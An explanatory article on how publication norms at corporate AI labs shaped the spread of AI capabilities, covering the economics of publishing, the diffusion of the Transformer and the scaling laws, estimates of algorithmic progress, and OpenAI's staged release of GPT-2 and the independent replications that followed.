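# How publication norms at industrial labs shaped the diffusion of AI capabilities

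## What did company AI labs publish, and why?

A publication norm is a shared expectation, or a company rule, about which research results a lab makes public, when, and in how much detail. During the 2010s, a handful of technology companies ran AI labs much like university departments, where researchers wrote papers, presented them at open conferences and often put their software online for free. Rivals built on these papers. The spread of ideas, code, data and trained models from the organisation that made them to others is called diffusion. After 2019, and more sharply after 2023, the same companies began to share less of their research. AI policy researchers still disagree about how much the earlier openness sped up the technology, and whether it helped AI safety research as much.

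Google started Google Brain in 2011, bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014, and merged the two in April 2023. Facebook opened Facebook AI Research in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who kept his professorship at New York University. Microsoft Research, founded in 1991, covered all of computer science. The Chinese search company Baidu opened a deep learning institute in 2013 and a Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged its staff to publish, and added a for-profit arm in 2019.

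Google placed 178 papers at the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, the field's most prestigious conference, more than any university. Microsoft placed 95, slightly fewer than Stanford or MIT. These figures come from Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. Google was an outlier, though. *Comparing Corporate and University Publication Activity in AI/ML*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that nearly all the major company labs published significantly fewer machine-learning papers than universities did, but that the company papers drew significantly more citations.

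### What a lab makes

A modern AI system is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network's architecture determines which operations it performs and in what order. Google researchers published the Transformer architecture in 2017, and it later spread to almost every large language model. The weights start out random, and training sets them. To train a language model, a computer feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After a huge number of repetitions, the network predicts text well. People choose some settings before training starts, such as the size of the network and the size of each shift, and these are called hyperparameters.

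Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) report in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that the compute used to train models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, compared with the usual estimate of every two years for computer chips. Training therefore became more expensive even as hardware improved. Producing the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, can cost tens of millions of dollars, while an architecture fits on a page and costs almost nothing to copy.

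Researchers sort their work by purpose into capabilities research, which aims to make models able to do more, and safety research, which aims to make them behave as intended and to find and limit the harm they can do. An algorithmic innovation is a change in method that gives better results from the same compute, or the same results from less compute, so it is capabilities work almost by definition. Interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it, usually counts as safety work.

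A lot of research is relevant to both safety and capabilities. Shevlane discusses the example of scaling research, which predicts how a model's performance improves as size and compute grow. People at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, regarded it as relevant to safety because it makes training less mysterious, but it also helps developers build stronger models. Safety research can also be risky to publish. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, but some work on defending models against attack is safer to keep private because attackers could learn from it how to beat the defences.

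### From the idea to the finished model

When a lab trains a model that works better than any before it, it can release very little of the work or nearly all of it. What rivals can do next depends heavily on how much it releases.

At a minimum, a lab can disclose in a talk or blog post that a certain kind of network, trained in roughly a certain way, does well. This tells rivals which direction to fund, but they still have to find settings that work, and every failed attempt uses compute.

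A full paper removes much of that search. It describes the architecture, reports results on standard tests and sometimes lists the hyperparameters. A competent team with enough data and computers can then attempt a replication, which means deliberately rebuilding that model. More often, a team either adopts one published innovation in its own model or does incremental research, building something comparable by extending known methods without trying to copy a particular model. Under the rules of the major conferences, nobody owns the ideas in a paper, and other researchers who use them only have to cite it.

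Papers leave out details, sometimes because the writers don't realise they matter, while working code contains them all. Conferences came to expect researchers to release their code, but company labs did so less often than universities. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. All-academic teams released their code about 81% of the time, and their statistical model implies a rate about 32 percentage points lower for all-industry teams. With such a small sample, the size of the gap is quite uncertain, though its direction is what one would expect.

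Even with the code, a rival may lack the training data. Google researchers wrote papers about JFT-300M, an internal collection of labelled images, but did not share the dataset, and Facebook had similar in-house datasets. Outsiders could follow the method in such a paper and still be unable to reproduce its result.

Releasing a model's weights changes the situation most abruptly, because anyone who downloads them avoids the cost of training. They can run the model, train it further on their own examples, or study how it works, and the owner can't recall it. Such a model is called open-weight, whether or not its data and training method are public. The levels of disclosure therefore can't be ranked in a simple order. A company that downloads the weights gets a working model but may not learn how to make the next one, while a company that reads a thorough paper learns the method but still has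 to pay for training.

Giving customers access through an application programming interface (API) reveals less than releasing the weights. The owner keeps the model on its own computers, and customers send it text and receive text back over the internet, as with OpenAI's GPT-3. One researcher told Shevlane that these customers cannot alter the weights, remove layers, or look at the activity inside the network. A rival can still measure what the model is good at and train another model on its answers. The owner can watch how people use the model and cut off their access.

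### Why a company would give results away

Large corporate laboratories such as those of AT&T, Du Pont, IBM and Xerox once produced the transistor, the laser and the graphical user interface, but over three decades most firms withdrew from basic research and left it to universities. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) reported in *The De-democratization of AI* that AI was an exception, and that companies had significantly increased their presence in the field. They left the reason to future research.

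People inside the labs most readily explained publishing as a way to hire. In the standard economic account, firms prefer secrecy, their scientists prefer to publish, and the two sides bargain. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) summarises a finding by the economist Scott Stern and others that scientists accept lower pay for the right to publish. AI researchers seem to have got both high pay and the right to publish. Brian Lee, who worked at Google Brain until Google laid him off in January 2023, puts pay there at roughly ten times the academic level in *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023). The people the companies wanted also had public records to keep up. According to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, young and highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move from universities to industry.

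Apple's change of policy is close to a test of whether publishing helps a company hire researchers. Fortune (2016) reported that Apple, to protect future products, had banned its researchers from publishing, and that the ban hurt its ability to attract top people. In 2015 Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said that "Apple is off the scale in terms of secrecy", as quoted by Cult of Mac. LeCun, who was competing with Apple for staff, said in late 2016 that its closed approach could stop it hiring the best, according to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*. That December, at NeurIPS in Barcelona, Apple's director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced that the company would start to publish. The stated goal was to attract and retain talent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence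 research* (2016). Apple's first paper appeared before the end of the month.

Apple, an unusually secretive company, gave up some of its secrecy and cited hiring as the reason. This is decent evidence that the pressure to publish was real, but weaker evidence that publishing solved the hiring problem. Apple's privacy rules also put off some recruits, who wanted data that Apple did not collect, and press reports of the time contain no count of hires before and after the change. Lee recalls not considering Apple during a job search because it had so little presence in machine learning. That complaint is as much about visibility as about the right to publish.

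Secrecy also had limited value, because a researcher who knows how a system works can resign and take that knowledge to a competitor. Lee lists this among the main reasons Google published so freely. If an idea is likely to leak within a year or two anyway, the firm may as well publish it and get the credit. For a time, Google also tied researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work, because even committees of senior researchers struggled to judge which of their colleagues' projects mattered. Papers also demonstrated technical competence to investors and customers.

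Two arguments from 1990 hold that firms do research partly to learn from outsiders. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company needs its own research to recognise, understand and use outside discoveries, an ability they called absorptive capacity. Nathan Rosenberg argued that firms fund basic research partly to gain entry to a scientific network, where people share unfinished results and tacit know-how with those who have something to offer in return. Both arguments fit AI in the 2010s fairly well, since useful ideas were appearing in many places at once. But absorptive capacity is only indirectly a reason to publish, because a lab can read others' work without publishing its own. The network argument is a more direct reason, since it requires a firm to give something back.

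Shvadron describes a return from publishing that is easier to measure. Outsiders extend the published work for free, and the company can use their extensions. For example, IBM discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, and sixteen IBM patents, worth an estimated $146 million, cited the original paper. Outsiders cited it in 6,166 publications, and another 563 IBM patents, worth about $1.9 billion, drew on that later literature. The $1.9 billion is an upper limit, because some of those patents might have existed without the follow-on papers. Among American public firms from 1990 to 2012, companies' own patents cited only 7% of their publications directly, but cited another 33% indirectly, through outsiders' papers that built on them.

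Good papers attract both outside interest and company money, so a correlation between the two would be weak evidence that one causes the other. Shvadron instead uses chance differences in how much attention papers get. Journals group papers into issues more or less at random, and an issue that includes famous authors draws more readers to its other papers. This extra attention led to more research spending, better patenting and higher staff retention at the firms that published those papers. The retention result is surprising because managers tend to fear that publishing advertises their employees to competitors. But the data stop in 2012, before most of the AI labs existed, and the method depends on printed journals, whereas AI research spreads through conferences and online preprints. The study therefore suggests that outside attention could have similar effects at AI labs, but it doesn't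 measure how large they would be.

Google released the weights of its language model BERT in 2018. By 2021, about 3% of NeurIPS papers, 65 in all, were about BERT or its close relatives, according to a count by Besiroglu and colleagues. Google did not have to pay for the papers that came from outside the company.

Free software worked in a similar way. Google released TensorFlow, its toolkit for building and training neural networks, in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch. Outside users find bugs and contribute improvements, new employees already know the company's tools, and a widely used toolkit can become a standard that competitors have to work with. Free software can also help sell other products, and TensorFlow ran well on Google's own AI chips, which the company rents out through its cloud business. But Lee describes how PyTorch, running on Nvidia's chips, overtook TensorFlow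 within a few years and wiped out a lead that Google had expected to keep.

### Patents

Instead of keeping a method secret, a company can patent it. The company discloses how the method works and in exchange gets the right, usually for twenty years, to stop others from using it. Company labs sometimes patented methods that they also published in conference papers, though Shevlane describes the practice as not widespread. Google applied for a patent on the Transformer in 2017, the year the paper came out, and the US patent office granted it in October 2019.

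On paper, the patent gave Google a claim over the design on which much of the industry came to depend. OpenAI, Facebook and others built on the Transformer in the years that followed, but Google did not sue them over it. This is probably because it is hard to prove what runs inside a competitor's data centre, small changes to a design may fall outside the patent, and large technology firms hold enough patents to countersue. Publishing also provides some of the same protection more cheaply, because nobody else can patent a method once it is public. Besiroglu and colleagues include this among the reasons why corporate labs publish.

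### When publishing stops paying

The companies' best protection was that rivals needed more than ideas to compete with them. Economists use the term "complementary assets" for the other things a firm needs to make money from an idea. Hartmann, in a thesis on data as a source of competitive advantage, proposes that data is such an asset and that it partly explains why corporate research grew in AI while it declined elsewhere. Computers are another. If a university group improved machine translation using a Google paper, Google could offer the improvement to a billion people, which the university could not do. Publishing therefore did the companies little harm as long as few others had comparable resources.

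The other side of the account is what rivals gain. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, describe corporate research as a balance between the benefit from using science in the firm's own inventions and the cost when competitors use it. The 2020 manuscript of the article contains a simple model with two firms, of which only one does research. That firm's value is

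v₀ = Π₀(d₀, d₁) − φ(r₀)·d₀ − γ·r₀

where d₀ and d₁ are the amounts of innovation by the firm and its rival, Π₀ is the firm's profit in the product market, r₀ is its research, φ is the cost of each unit of its own innovation (which falls as research rises), and γ is the price of research. The firm should add research until

−d₀·(∂φ/∂r₀) = γ − (∂Π₀/∂d₁)·(∂d₁/∂r₀)

The left side is what one more unit of research saves the firm on its own innovation. The right side is the price of that unit plus the profit lost because the rival has learned from it too. (The rival's innovation lowers the firm's profit, so the last term, after the minus sign, adds to the cost.)

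They tested this on 3,807 American manufacturing firms between 1980 and 2015, counting an invention as using a company's science if its patent cited the company's paper. Firms published more when their own patents used the work and less when rivals' patents did, and the stock market's valuation of their science followed the same pattern. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect, and a sample of manufacturers is weak direct evidence about Google or Facebook. Still, their example of Xerox brings AI to mind. The laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business, earned back the cost of the company's Palo Alto research centre, while Apple, Microsoft and 3Com used many of the centre's other discoveries.

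In this model research leaks automatically, so a company can protect itself only by doing less of it. An AI company can also continue the research and stop describing it. Lee's account of Google shows most clearly when that becomes attractive. Lee argued that Google published key work on language because it would gain from growth in the whole field. In peacetime, spending money to grow the market makes sense if the company's own share grows by more than it spent. In wartime, a competitor's gains matter as well. OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft created a competitor with the customers and computers to sell products based on the same published ideas, and Lee concluded that the case for publishing to grow the field almost certainly no longer held at Google. Publishing still helped with hiring, but by then salaries, computers and private data could also attract researchers. The wartime argument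 applied more strongly to a paper on how to train a better chatbot, which could help Microsoft's products, than to one on machine smell, Lee's own subject, which gave Microsoft nothing to sell.

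## How did the Transformer and the scaling laws pass between companies?

Most of today's language models build on the Transformer, a network architecture published by Google, and the scaling laws, published formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, training data and training compute. Between 2014 and 2023, both passed through several companies, and at most steps a rival improved the idea and published the improvement.

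### From a university group to Google

In 2014 the leading neural networks for translation were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, updating a list of numbers that summarizes what it has read so far. That year, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google and a group at the University of Montreal both published the usual design, in which an encoder compressed the whole source sentence into one list of fixed length and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. Translations got worse as sentences got longer, because the list stayed the same size.

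Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept the recurrent networks but saved the encoder's summary at every source word. Before writing each word, their decoder scores all the source positions for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the saved summaries. They called this attention. With models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the English-to-French BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. All three worked at universities, in Bremen and Montreal, and they put their code online.

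In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) at Google built the Transformer around self-attention, which relates the words of a passage to one another. Other researchers had used self-attention before, mostly alongside a recurrent network, and Google's contribution was to remove that network. The team also borrowed residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, from researchers at Microsoft.

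For each word, self-attention computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares a word's query with the key of every word in the passage, and a close match produces a large weight. The word's new representation is the weighted average of all the values. In "the dog lost its collar", for example, a trained network might give "dog" a large weight when it processes "its". For a whole passage at once, the calculation is

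Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the words, dₖ is the length of a key, and softmax converts each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one.

Self-attention is a handful of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast. GPUs perform thousands of operations at the same time, as long as none depends on another's result. A recurrent network can't process the 500th word until it has finished the 499th. For a 500-word passage with each word represented by 512 numbers, the formulas in Vaswani and colleagues' paper give about 130 million operations per layer for either design, ignoring constant factors. But the recurrent network needs 500 successive steps to do them, while self-attention needs a small fixed number.

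The largest Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs. The previous best, a combination of several Facebook models, scored two points lower and used more than three times the compute. The Google team released its training code in the tensor2tensor library.

### From Google to OpenAI and back

The first Transformer had an encoder and a decoder. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018), Liu, Saleh and colleagues at Google Brain, including Łukasz Kaiser and Noam Shazeer, who had also worked on the Transformer, dropped the encoder. This removed almost half of the parameters. Their task was to write the opening of a Wikipedia article from its cited sources and web search results, which can run to many thousands of words. They joined the sources and the article into one sequence and trained the decoder to predict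 each next word. The original design could not learn from inputs of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the decoder alone kept improving up to 4,000, where the GPUs ran out of memory.

OpenAI announced its first GPT model in June 2018, a year after the Transformer paper. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues took the decoder-only design from the Wikipedia paper and most other details from the original Transformer. Earlier researchers, some of them at Google, had already trained recurrent networks on unlabelled text before adapting them to a particular task. The OpenAI team did the same with a Transformer, training a 12-layer decoder on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then adjusting it with small sets of labelled examples. The model beat the previous best results on nine of twelve language tasks. In the post announcing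 it, *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018), OpenAI called the approach "a combination of two existing ideas" and said it was also releasing the system.

It's fairly clear that OpenAI got the Transformer from the paper, perhaps with help from the public code, and did not need to hire its inventors. None of them had joined OpenAI by 2018, and Kaiser, one of the inventors, moved there only in 2021. Sutskever, who worked on GPT, had left Google to help found OpenAI in 2015, before the Transformer existed.

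Google, which had introduced the Transformer, built on OpenAI's GPT within four months. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, kept OpenAI's two training stages but changed the first. GPT predicts the next word from the words before it, while BERT uses the Transformer's encoder and learns to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. Both companies published their scores on GLUE, a collection of language tests. BERT scored 80.5, which was 7.7 points above the previous record, the 72.8 that Radford and colleagues had reported for GPT. BERT also broke GPT's record on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

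Google then released BERT's code and weights, so others could test its design choices one at a time. In July 2019 researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington published RoBERTa, which kept BERT's architecture, trained it for longer on about ten times as much text, and dropped one of its two training objectives. Scores rose considerably, and the team concluded that Google had undertrained BERT. Facebook released the improved weights. It made this progress unusually cheaply because Google had already paid to find out that the basic method worked.

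In September 2019, as models were outgrowing the memory of a single chip, Nvidia published the method and code for Megatron-LM, which splits the matrices inside each Transformer layer across several GPUs. Nvidia used it to train a GPT-style model with 8.3 billion parameters. The company had less reason than most companies to keep the work secret, since it makes most of the GPUs that AI labs use and anyone who trained a larger model would need more of them.

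### The scaling laws

By then it was clear that bigger models did better, but less clear how much better, or whether a lab with more compute should use it for a larger model or more text. Baidu researchers had published curves in 2017 showing that error fell smoothly as data grew. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others at OpenAI published a fuller study of Transformers. They found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, followed simple power laws in model size, data and compute. They advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model.

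DeepMind corrected the advice in March 2022. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that labs should increase parameters and data in roughly equal proportion. Their formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the error from having too small a model, the second is the error from having too little data, and 1.69 is the floor, the unpredictability of the text itself. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is C = 6ND. If a lab always picks the best split, the formula reduces to

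L(C) = 1.69 + (5.4 × 10¹⁹ / C)^(1/6.5)

Progress along this curve is expensive. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute.

The table shows how each rule would divide 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about what GPT-3 used, and the loss DeepMind's formula predicts for each split.

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 495 billion | 100 billion | 2.07 |
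| DeepMind, 2022 | 24 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.96 |

Under the OpenAI rule, the model-size term contributes only 0.04 to the loss and the data term contributes 0.34, because the model is huge and trained on too little text. Under the DeepMind rule, the two terms contribute 0.12 and 0.15. This lowers the total loss only from 2.07 to 1.96, but a lab using the DeepMind rule could reach 2.07 with about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly an eleventh of the compute budget.

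The 24 billion figure is uncertain. A 2024 replication attempt led by Tamay Besiroglu found that the constants in DeepMind's formula fitted the data poorly and disagreed with the paper's other two methods, which suggest about 20 tokens per parameter. That rule would give 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Both estimates call for fewer parameters and more training tokens, and DeepMind tested that change directly. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat its earlier Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, using about the same compute.

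OpenAI's scaling rule was wrong because the team used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and used the same warm-up period for every training run, according to later work cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, fell between OpenAI's rule and DeepMind's. By publishing, OpenAI spread the mistaken advice along with the useful discovery, but it also gave DeepMind a precise claim to test.

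Meta, formerly Facebook, released LLaMA in February 2023, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. DeepMind's rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but Meta's researchers pointed out that a company also pays every time someone uses the model, and a small model is cheaper to run. So they trained small models on far more tokens than DeepMind's rule recommends. The smallest was trained on a trillion tokens, or about 140 per parameter. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of its parameters.

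### What moved with people

The Transformer and the scaling laws spread between companies mostly through papers and code, but later the researchers moved too. All eight of the Transformer's inventors eventually left Google. Aidan Gomez, who worked on it as an intern, co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Shazeer left in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI and returned to Google in 2024. Kaplan and McCandlish, who worked on the scaling laws, left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. About two years later, Anthropic trained Claude 2 with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the third-largest training run known at the time (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023, *Who is leading in AI?*). The French company Mistral, founded in 2023, had one founder from the Chinchilla team and two from the LLaMA team.

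It is hard to say how much unpublished knowledge these people brought with them. A new company can use a published formula to divide its compute, but keeping a run going for weeks on thousands of chips takes other knowledge, and people who have done it before have much of it. Money and chips mattered as well, and founders with famous papers found it easier to raise money. The dates suggest that the early steps spread mainly through papers. Anthropic and Mistral drew on both published papers and experienced people, and outsiders have no good way to separate the effects of the two.

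### How much was the Transformer worth?

In an earlier survey, Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that reaching a given level of performance took about 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

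They measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute C to reach some loss and a new method needs only C/f, the gain is f. Earlier work mostly treated gains as scale-independent, meaning that f is fixed and a trick that saves half the compute in a small model also saves half in a large one. If f changes with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and it could be modest in a small experiment but very large in a frontier model.

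Gundlach and colleagues first took a small modern Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and swapped one component at a time for an older version. Most components mattered little. A newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a newer way of marking word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each training step adjusts the weights, gave less than 5%. The gains also didn't multiply. Based on the separate tests, four improvements from after 2017 should have given a 3.4-fold gain together, but undoing all four at once lost only a factor of 1.3. They suspect that an old component does worse in a modern system than it did among components of its own time. If so, multiplying the gains reported in separate papers overestimates progress.

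The second set of experiments compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network that dominated language work before 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes on the same web text. The LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which is poor, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. In the power laws from their November 2026 revision, the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute. The Transformer's compute advantage at equal loss therefore grows roughly as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Post-2017 improvements to the Transformer barely changed its exponent.

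Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute budgets of 2023, added estimates from other papers for some inventions they did not test, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain. For 2025 budgets the total was 21,400-fold, including a factor of 846 from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a factor of nearly 10 from the switch from OpenAI's scaling rule to DeepMind's. Because the gains multiply, their shares are best compared by logarithm, which attributes about two-thirds of the total to the Transformer and most of the rest to the change of scaling rule. Their November revision lowers the 2023 figure to 3,360, but the abstract they presented at the ICML conference in 2026 still gives 6,930.

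The finding that the Transformer and the scaling correction made up most of the gain is more reliable than either total. The experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2025 figure extrapolates the curves to about a million times more compute. In the revised paper, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the 2023 total anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the curves are held to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to more than two million if they are not. The Transformer and the scaling correction still made up most of the gain throughout.

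A better LSTM would also shrink the gap. Researchers have spent years tuning Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so nobody really knows how well a large, carefully tuned one would do. But counting operations leaves out the advantage that Vaswani and colleagues stressed most. An LSTM can't use a GPU as fully as a Transformer can, so the same number of operations takes longer and costs more. The saving in money and time was probably larger than the saving in FLOP.

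The 22,000 estimate may be too high. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that models with better algorithms also tend to use more compute, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate in surveys of published models, and that correcting for this could cut the estimate by a factor of ten. That would lower it to about 2,200, below the revised 3,360, and leave no unexplained progress.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, raises another objection in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Gundlach and colleagues assigned a fixed gain of 2 to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 at much larger scales, where the gains were still growing. If those figures are right, scale-dependent ideas matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues claim, but the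 Transformer's share of the total is smaller.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, as a separate check. Progress there was about 1.6 times a year, close to what the paper implies for models of that size. But for 2019 to 2023 the contest suggests a 6.8-fold gain, against 2.9-fold from the experiments. Gundlach attributes part of the difference to tricks that work only in small models, and thinks the paper probably missed some inventions from those years.

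The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Compared with an LSTM, ever larger Transformers appear to improve by about 63% a year even if nobody invents anything, because their advantage grows with compute. This apparent algorithmic progress disappears when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer.

Anyone could read Google's paper for free, but a university group training a tiny model got perhaps a sixfold saving from it, while a company with a frontier budget got one in the hundreds. Forethought also concludes that nobody could have kept the Transformer undiscovered for long, because at today's scale even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, which would be hard to miss. That seems right for anyone who tried the idea on a large budget, but someone would still have had to think of trying it.

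## What changed with GPT-2 in 2019?

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of its principles. The company still published most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. According to Shevlane, no other prominent lab was making this argument in public. Two months earlier, OpenAI staff and a group of mostly Oxford and Cambridge academics had written a report on malicious uses of AI. They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons, and left the question open.

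OpenAI first acted on the Charter's prediction with GPT-2, which it developed during 2018. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT, and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that staff had described the model to people as deepfakes for text, and that some of those people had urged them not to release it before the US midterm elections in November 2018.

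OpenAI had other motives besides fear of misuse. The same employee called the decision partly symbolic, arguing that AI was progressing fast and that labs would not be ready when it mattered unless they started changing their habits while the idea still seemed like a joke. OpenAI also felt pressure from Google, whose researchers in January 2019 had listed writing realistic, long articles among the exciting uses of a related model, Transformer-XL. OpenAI wanted to frame the public discussion first.

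### The four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It released a model about a twelfth of the size, the code for generating text with it, and a technical paper.

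The paper described the architecture, the model sizes and how OpenAI had collected its text, by following links that Reddit users had posted and others had upvoted. So OpenAI published most of the method while withholding the full trained model. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

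In May OpenAI named the approach "staged release", which meant releasing a family of models gradually and leaving time after each release to study its effects.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What came with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Large collections of sample outputs from all four models |
| 20 August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models with research partners |
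| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

Before each release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of the model, how soon others would publish something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the smaller versions. It also gave four outside research groups access to the larger models. One of them, at Cornell, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's articles out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small last increase as a reason to release the full model, an argument that depends on the 774-million model already being public.

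Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and the model produced propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low for the detector to be used on its own. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in a hundred were machine-written, then out of 10,000 articles it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 written by people. About five in six flags would be false.

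OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. Its staff had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is weak evidence about the full model, which OpenAI had not yet released, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat. But full-size copies by other groups had been public since August, and nobody had reported misuse of those either.

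### The replications

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet released a full-size copy.

In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that they built to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. The project took about two months. They put the training code online but shared the largest model only with researchers who asked by email. The lead researcher, Rowan Zellers, checked these people by searching for their names on Google.

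Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who had never used a Transformer, announced a replication of GPT-2 in June. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* reports that the project took about 200 hours of work and that Google lent the chips free. Leahy planned to release the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, explained the possible misuses in a call but did not quite persuade him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, argued that GPT-2 was probably fairly harmless, but that labs would one day build systems that weren't and would need to be able to take their time without other researchers punishing them for it. Leahy agreed at once and kept the weights private. The copy also turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's model.

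Two days after OpenAI's August release, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of *OpenGPT-2*, a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Two master's students at Brown University, who had no experience of language modelling, had done most of the work. They adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links. OpenAI's paper said little about how the company had cleaned its text, and its researchers did not answer the students' emails, but the copy scored only slightly worse than the original on most tests. The students estimated that one training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. In September Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users choose the style of the text, and the Grover team released its largest model.

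Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's policy delayed when a malicious actor could download a comparable model by about four to seven months, and calls the policy a partial success. Withholding the data and training code seems to have achieved very little, since students could reconstruct both. The cost of computing did more to slow people down, and it would have slowed them for longer without Google. Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained on Google's chips. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that Google wanted papers that showed off its hardware, which was then easier to use for such large models than Nvidia's. Google's team was happy to help, but asked the students to release their model quietly.

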